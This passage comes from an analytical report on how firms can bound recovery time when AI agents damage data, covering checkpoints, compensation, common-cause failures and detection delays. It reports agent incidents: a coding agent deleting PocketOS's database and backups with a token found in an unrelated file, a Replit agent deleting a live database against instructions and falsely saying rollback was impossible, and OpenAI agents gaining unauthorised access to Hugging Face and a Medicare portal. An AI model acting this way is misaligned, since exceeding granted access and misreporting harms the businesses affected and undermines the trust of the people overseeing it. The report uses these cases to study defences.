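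All of these tests used small invented files or databases on a local computer, and the simulated colleague never edited at the same moment as the undo, so the results can't show how often restores destroy work in real organisations. They do show that matching the original state isn't enough to prove that a recovery succeeded. If the firm runs a demonstration test of its restore procedure, testers should add genuine orders after each induced fault and count the recovery as a failure if any of those orders disappear.

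### Where an agent should resume

After a failure, an agent can restart its task or continue from a checkpoint. Continuing saves work, but the latest checkpoint may be a bad place to resume. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version, while checkpoint B is newer but its contents failed a required check. If a tool then fails, software that always loads the latest checkpoint will load B.

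Zhang and Liu tested this rule in four scripted cases and in 20 cases with documents written by a language model. The rule chose the forbidden checkpoint in all 24 cases. Each time, the software restored that checkpoint exactly, and the finished work passed its final check. A rule that considered only approved checkpoints chose correctly every time. They built the cases so that the latest checkpoint was the wrong one, so the results don't measure how common the problem is.

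The starting point can matter even when the finished document passes its final checks. For the model-written documents, those checks only looked for particular text, such as a required phrase or citation. They can miss errors in a bad checkpoint, like the agent's mistaken note about duplicate customers.

Sometimes an agent has a good checkpoint but no safe next action. Suppose it asks a supplier to ship 500 boxes and the connection drops before any reply. If it tries again, the firm may receive 1,000. Zhang and Liu say the software should be able to refuse to continue in such cases. In 36 test runs, their software continued in the 12 cases where the rules required it and stopped in the 24 where the rules forbade continuing. The researchers supplied the rules and the facts, so the runs tested whether the software followed rules, not how well it judged. A correct refusal could still make recovery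 late, because the time a clerk spends phoning the supplier counts towards the recovery time.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when other work already depends on the step that failed. In its example, one part of a scheduling assistant proposes meeting times, and another picks a time and sends the invitations. The first part then turns out to have used an out-of-date calendar. The software can easily rerun the first part, but the new list may not include the time in the invitations.

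Yang and colleagues' system, DART, blocks a partial rollback if completed work has used the failed step's output, or if the rollback would go back past an effect that its rules treat as irreversible. Otherwise it resumes from the latest permitted checkpoint. In the hardest form-filling cases, it repeated one action, compared with 29 for a complete rerun. In an audit of 47 recoveries, it allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and the researchers found none of the 35 unsafe. Even if those 35 were a random sample, they would show only that fewer than about 8% of allowed rollbacks are unsafe, at 95% confidence.

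When DART blocks a rollback, it reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues describe this as safe but wasteful, but it is safe only inside the system. Rerunning the whole scheduling task would send a second set of invitations to people who may already have rearranged their day. DART also needs a visible error to start from, such as a timeout, and the merged records produced none.

### Defining an acceptable state by its consequences

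Restoring a database to an earlier recovery point can't make a stranger forget an address, heal an injury or undo a decision that somebody made because of a false message. If the firm defines an acceptable state as the world as it was at 13:45, it can't recover from any fault that has reached a customer. If the definition mentions only the database, the firm can meet its bound while strangers still know the addresses. The definition therefore has to cover what happened to people as well as what the database contains.

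Defenders of a recoverability bound can reply that an acceptable state need not match the earlier one. Work in computing supports them: Elnozahy and colleagues require only that a recovered state be one that could have occurred in a correct run, and Korth and colleagues require only a consistent one. Businesses also settle many mistakes with refunds. If the firm charges a customer twice and returns the money that evening, few people would say it had failed to recover.

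The reply is convincing for a double charge but much weaker for a disclosure. No correct run of the firm's software sends a customer's address to a stranger, so the world after the disclosure fails even the relaxed test. Compensation can only reduce the later harm. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give free credit monitoring after a data breach as an example of compensation. Monitoring may help victims catch fraud early, but the thieves still have the data.

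The reply also leaves open who decides what is acceptable. In Waghmare and Sufi's R2 class, the "principal", the party whose authority the agent uses, decides. For the order database, that is the firm, which would then be judging whether its own compensation is acceptable. A customer who has moved house to escape a violent former partner might not consider any payment equivalent to keeping her address secret.

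A bound that relies on compensation has to specify what the firm will do about each kind of effect and when the firm may stop counting recovery time.

| Effect | Compensation | When the clock stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge | Refund the charge and any bank fees it caused | The customer has the money | Very little |
| Parcel sent to a stranger | Send a replacement and collect the first parcel | The customer has the right goods | A delay, and the stranger's knowledge of the order |
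| Day off work for a delivery that never came | Pay for the lost day | The customer has been paid | The lost day |
| Address sent to a stranger | Warn the customer and ask the stranger to delete the email | Never, if the customer is at risk | The stranger may remember the address |
| Injury from the wrong product | Pay for treatment and damages | Never | The injury |

The firm also needs a way to find everyone affected, which again requires a log that the restore doesn't erase. It needs a limit on the cost, because a promise of unlimited compensation is worthless if the firm can't pay. It should name somebody other than its own managers to settle disputes, and say who takes over if a refund fails. Most of these remedies take longer than 4 hours, so they need their own deadline. If the firm allows 14 days, the bound becomes

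P(database correct within 4 hours, compensation complete within 14 days, and no irreparable harm | failure) ≥ 0.99

Irreparable harm is an absorbing state in this bound, like the permanent loss of the database. The bound would still allow about one case every eleven years, which is far too many if the harm is a serious injury. The firm would therefore need a separate limit for injuries, like its limit on permanent loss, and restoring the system faster would not help the firm meet it.

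The world model would also have to include inboxes, parcels and customers' decisions. The firm could avoid some of that work by requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions, but approvals take staff time. Waghmare and Sufi applied a policy of this kind to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. It required approval for every action in R2 to R4, and for messages that might leak data the agent had read. The policy would have interrupted the runs 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, an agent handling 500 orders a day would need nearly 800 approvals a day, and clerks with that many requests might approve them without reading them.

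## Failures that go unnoticed or damage the means of recovery

Most of the calculations so far assume what engineers call independence, meaning that whatever breaks the database leaves its backups, alarms and repair staff unharmed. This is reasonable for a worn-out disk, but an agent that can write to the database may also be able to reach the backups and logs.

Suppose the firm's engineers practise restoring a backup on 1,000 ordinary days, and the restore fails once. They have estimated that a backup is unusable about 0.1% of the time. The recoverability bound depends on a different number, which is the probability that the backup is unusable given that the database has just failed. The two are equal only if faults don't affect backups. If 2% of serious faults are deletions that also destroy the backups, the probability is

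0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021

The firm then misses its bound of 0.99, even though its tests were accurate. Another 1,000 practice restores wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent isn't deleting anything during them.

### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several protections that engineers had counted as independent. Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to estimate how much such events matter. Suppose that each of two protections fails on a fraction q of the occasions when the firm needs it, and that a fraction β of those failures come from a cause that disables both. Then

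P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If two backups each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of their failures are shared, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925. The last column below assumes that a shared cause disables all three backups.

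| Share of failures with a common cause | Two backups fail together | Three backups fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 5,050 | Once in 9,900 |
| 10% | Once in 925 | Once in 1,000 |
| 50% | Once in 199 | Once in 200 |

When 10% of failures are shared, a third backup hardly helps. The firm would gain much more by keeping two backups and cutting shared failures to 1%.

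Railway, a company that rents out servers and databases, had a common-cause failure in May 2026. It had spread the system that controls its network over several of Google's data-centre zones so that losing one zone wouldn't stop the system. Google then suspended Railway's account, and the whole system went offline, according to a post by Railway's chief executive, copied in Backlist's *Railway outage postmortem* (2026). In another post on Backlist, he wrote that losing every zone in one cloud "was not in our threat model". Railway's remedy was to run part of the system with each of its suppliers.

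Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from years of plant records. A new agent has no such records, and β also depends on the kind of fault. A disk failure will rarely affect two backups in different cities, but if one password controls both, anyone who has it can delete both. Alarms can also share faults with the systems they monitor. If the firm uses a second copy of the agent's model to check the agent's merges, that copy may misread the instruction about duplicate accounts in the same way.

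### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments, and it kept its database with Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted that database. Railway and the founder of PocketOS published differing accounts of what was lost.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it found mismatched login details and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token, which works like a password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. The live database and the backups on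 the same volume were gone in nine seconds, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane noticed quickly and alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored the old copy, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. On Saturday morning, people had arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

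In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and it used its own means to recover the database with all the customer's data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

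The accounts also differ over the token. Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited powers, while Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

Both accounts of the backups could be right if PocketOS lost the copies it could see and Railway kept others. But customers had little reason to count on those other copies. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after a similar deletion on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that it was immediate and permanent. An auditor shouldn't give the firm credit for a backup unless the supplier has promised to restore it within a stated time.

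PocketOS would have missed a 4-hour limit however an acceptable state was defined. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so almost all the delay came from the damage to the means of recovery.

Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that customers made through its website, and customers could cancel them in that time. The agent had used another route, which had no delay. Railway has since applied the delay to that route and to backups. If the delay had applied to the agent's deletion, PocketOS could have cancelled it.

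The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If the firm's agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone. People can also misunderstand the delay. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw that a deleted volume was still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and repeated it several times. Railway had emailed a link for restoring the volume, but an agent with access to the mailbox could delete that message too.

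### A wrong report that recovery is impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing, and told him that a rollback couldn't restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases.

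The backup was intact in this case, but the agent had caused the failure and given the wrong advice about repairing it. A less persistent user might have started rebuilding the records by hand. In the earlier example, restoring the firm's database takes half an hour and rebuilding it takes about 17 hours. If the agent wrongly reported that the backups were gone in one fault out of 50, and staff believed it, 2% of recoveries would be late, twice what the bound allows. The firm's staff should therefore check the backups themselves, through an account the agent can't use.

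### When nobody notices

A fast restore can't compensate for slow detection. Suppose the time to notice a fault is exponentially distributed with a mean of two hours, and a restore always takes half an hour. About 17% of recoveries will take longer than 4 hours, and an instant restore would reduce this only to about 14%. To complete 99% of recoveries within the 4-hour bound with the half-hour restore, the firm would have to cut the mean detection time to about 46 minutes.

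Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection can take. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and to a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | 19 July | By 12 August |
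| OpenAI contacts the affected organisation about it | 20 July | 10 September |
| The affected organisation knows | By 16 July | 11 September |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first confirmed access at Hugging Face to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the agents at 17:37. OpenAI took more than eight days to notice the access and about five and a half hours more to begin stopping the agents. Stopping them as soon as the alert appeared would have shortened the total time by less than 3%.

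Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 20 July as the date OpenAI realised that its agents had caused it. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies' teams connected. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. A firm that relies on its agent's supplier to raise the alarm may therefore wait longer than one that monitors its own systems.

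The Medicare incident took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents presented to Australia's parliament. OpenAI recorded the incident 54 days after it happened and took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency read the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline four days after that, on 15 September. By then 88 days had passed since the incident, about 95% of them before the agency knew that anything was wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days rather than 83 because it counts from 18 June, the date in California when the access began.

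OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the company discovered its agent's hack of an Australian government health portal only when it reviewed earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack. The agency's monitoring had also missed the hack, and the prime minister said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

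Neither incident required a restore like the firm's, and taking a portal offline doesn't return it to an acceptable state. The dates are still useful because they separate three delays that "detection time" can combine: noticing the fault, telling the people who can repair it, and getting their attention. Services Australia checked the inbox for such warnings once a day. At that rate, a warning that arrives at a random moment has a one in six chance of being read within 4 hours. The firm could reduce this delay by requiring its supplier to telephone a member of staff who is always on call.

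Slow detection also makes repair records look better than they should, because a log of recovery times contains only the failures people have noticed. Until August, the Medicare incident would have been missing from any such log at OpenAI. If the firm's staff notice nine faults in a year and repair each within an hour, their records will show no repair longer than an hour, even if the agent has been corrupting another table since March.

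Even if its records are correct, the firm can meet the bound while one fault does damage for months. If one fault in 100 went unnoticed for 84 days and the other 99 each took an hour, the firm would satisfy its requirement of 0.99, but its mean recovery time would be 21 hours. A separate limit on detection time, like the one suggested for RTOs, would rule this out. The firm can support that limit with scheduled checks that compare orders with payment records.

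### Attackers who target the backups

Disaster-recovery planners already face attackers who target the means of recovery. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. A victim with a good backup can refuse to pay, so the attackers commonly find the backups and delete or encrypt them first, often with a stolen administrator's password. Records of ordinary disk failures are a poor guide to this risk, because the attackers choose what to destroy and when.

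A 2017 attack on the shipping company Maersk shows how copies can fail together. The malware, NotPetya, looked like ransomware but gave its victims no way to recover their data. Maersk stored its users' accounts and permissions on many servers that constantly copied one another, so any of them could replace a lost one. NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect from the network. Maersk used that server to rebuild the rest.

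Planners now try to create such separation on purpose. They keep at least one backup under a different account, with different passwords, and preferably disconnected from the network most of the time. They also put copies in write-once storage and lock them for longer than attackers may hide in a network before acting, which can be weeks. An old copy may contain the attackers' software, so staff have to check it before using it. This is why regulators qualified their two-hour recovery rule for cyberattacks.

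Write-once storage protects existing backups, but an attacker can still quietly stop the firm from making new ones. The backups are also useless if the only key for decrypting them is in the database they are meant to restore. The firm can find both problems by regularly restoring a recent backup on a separate machine, using nothing from the live system.

An AI agent poses less risk to backups than a ransomware gang in one respect and more in another. The PocketOS agent destroyed backups because they were on the volume it deleted, and nothing in either account suggests that it was looking for them. Storing them separately would probably have protected them. But a gang that wants a ransom has a reason to keep the data recoverable, while an agent that deletes a volume to clear an error has no such reason.

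### Choosing when to reset

If the firm can see trouble developing, it has to decide whether to restore immediately or wait. In *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, Kreidl (2025) analyses this choice for a computer system that may be attacked. The system is normal, under attack or failed, and at each stage the operator can wait, defend it, or reset it to normal. Defending and resetting each carry a penalty, such as lost service, and so does each stage the system spends under attack or failed. Waiting itself carries no penalty.

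The firm could use this model with one-hour stages. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of starting to make bad merges in each normal hour, and the damage has a 50% chance of becoming serious in each hour of bad merges. Each hour of bad merges costs $20. The firm can defend by having clerks check every change, which costs $400 an hour and ends the trouble half the time. A reset costs $500, takes an hour and, for now, always works.

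| What the firm does when bad merges begin | Mean time between serious failures | Long-run cost per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, and resets after a serious failure | 1,003 hours | $538 |
| Has clerks check every change | 3,005 hours | $712 |
| Resets immediately | No serious failures | $500 |

Checking every change triples the time between failures compared with waiting, and recovery takes one hour under both policies. Someone who compared only MTTF and MTTR would choose checking, even though it costs more than waiting. Kreidl concludes only that these two averages don't fully capture the long-term costs.

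The choice changes again if a reset can fail. Let a be the chance per stage that an attack begins, and f the chance per stage that an attack becomes a failure. Resetting immediately is cheaper than waiting, whatever the costs, if the probability that a reset works after a failure is below

f / (f + a)

For the firm this threshold is 0.5/0.501, or 99.8%. It should wait only if its resets after serious failures are more reliable than that. Serious failures are so rare here that the firm loses little by resetting each time trouble begins, whereas a failed reset leaves its database broken for at least another hour.

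This result depends on the operator always knowing the system's state, but the firm's staff usually don't know that the agent has started making bad merges. The model also assumes that a reset always works if it begins before the failure, and that the operator can repeat a failed reset until it succeeds. An agent that deletes the backups early would violate both assumptions. Reviewers rejected the manuscript in 2010 because they thought the model too simple for practical use, and Kreidl posted it essentially unreviewed in September 2025. The paper is more useful as evidence that averages can mislead than as a guide to any particular decision.

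### How much independence separation restores

Defenders of a recoverability bound can argue that dependence between an agent and its backups is a design fault that engineers know how to correct. Railway's off-site copies survived a deletion that removed everything PocketOS could see. If the firm keeps a write-once copy under an account whose password is never on the agent's machines, that copy should survive even if the agent orders everything deleted. The remaining causes that could destroy both the original data and the copy would be familiar ones, such as a fire or an unpaid bill. This argument is strong for digital records, which the firm can copy exactly and store anywhere.

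A capable agent can connect systems in ways that nobody planned. PocketOS hadn't knowingly given its agent permission to delete live data, so a diagram of intended permissions would have shown no route from the test environment to the backups. The agent found a route in a forgotten file. A world model that includes only the permissions the firm meant to grant would have the same gap, and a proof based on it would be valid but wouldn't apply to the actual system. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident draws a related lesson, that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

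Tests can partly answer this objection. The firm could cause 299 faults in a copy of its systems. If the agent never reached the protected backup, the firm could claim with 95% confidence that the agent would reach it in less than 1% of such faults. But, as with other trials, the result wouldn't apply to a more capable replacement, which might find a password that the old agent overlooked.

The firm can rely less on the agent's behaviour by keeping one copy physically disconnected. No software, however capable, can delete the data on a disk in a locked cupboard unless someone connects it at the wrong moment. Recovery from such a disk is slower, though, and a disk that staff update once a day can be a day out of date, so the firm would need a separate log of orders to fill the gap.

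Suppose staff can restore from the connected backup in half an hour after 98% of faults. After the other 2%, they have to fetch the disk from another site, which takes six hours. The disk prevents permanent loss, but the firm still misses its bound because only 98% of recoveries finish within four hours. To meet the bound, the firm would have to store the disk closer or prevent more of the faults that reach the connected backup.
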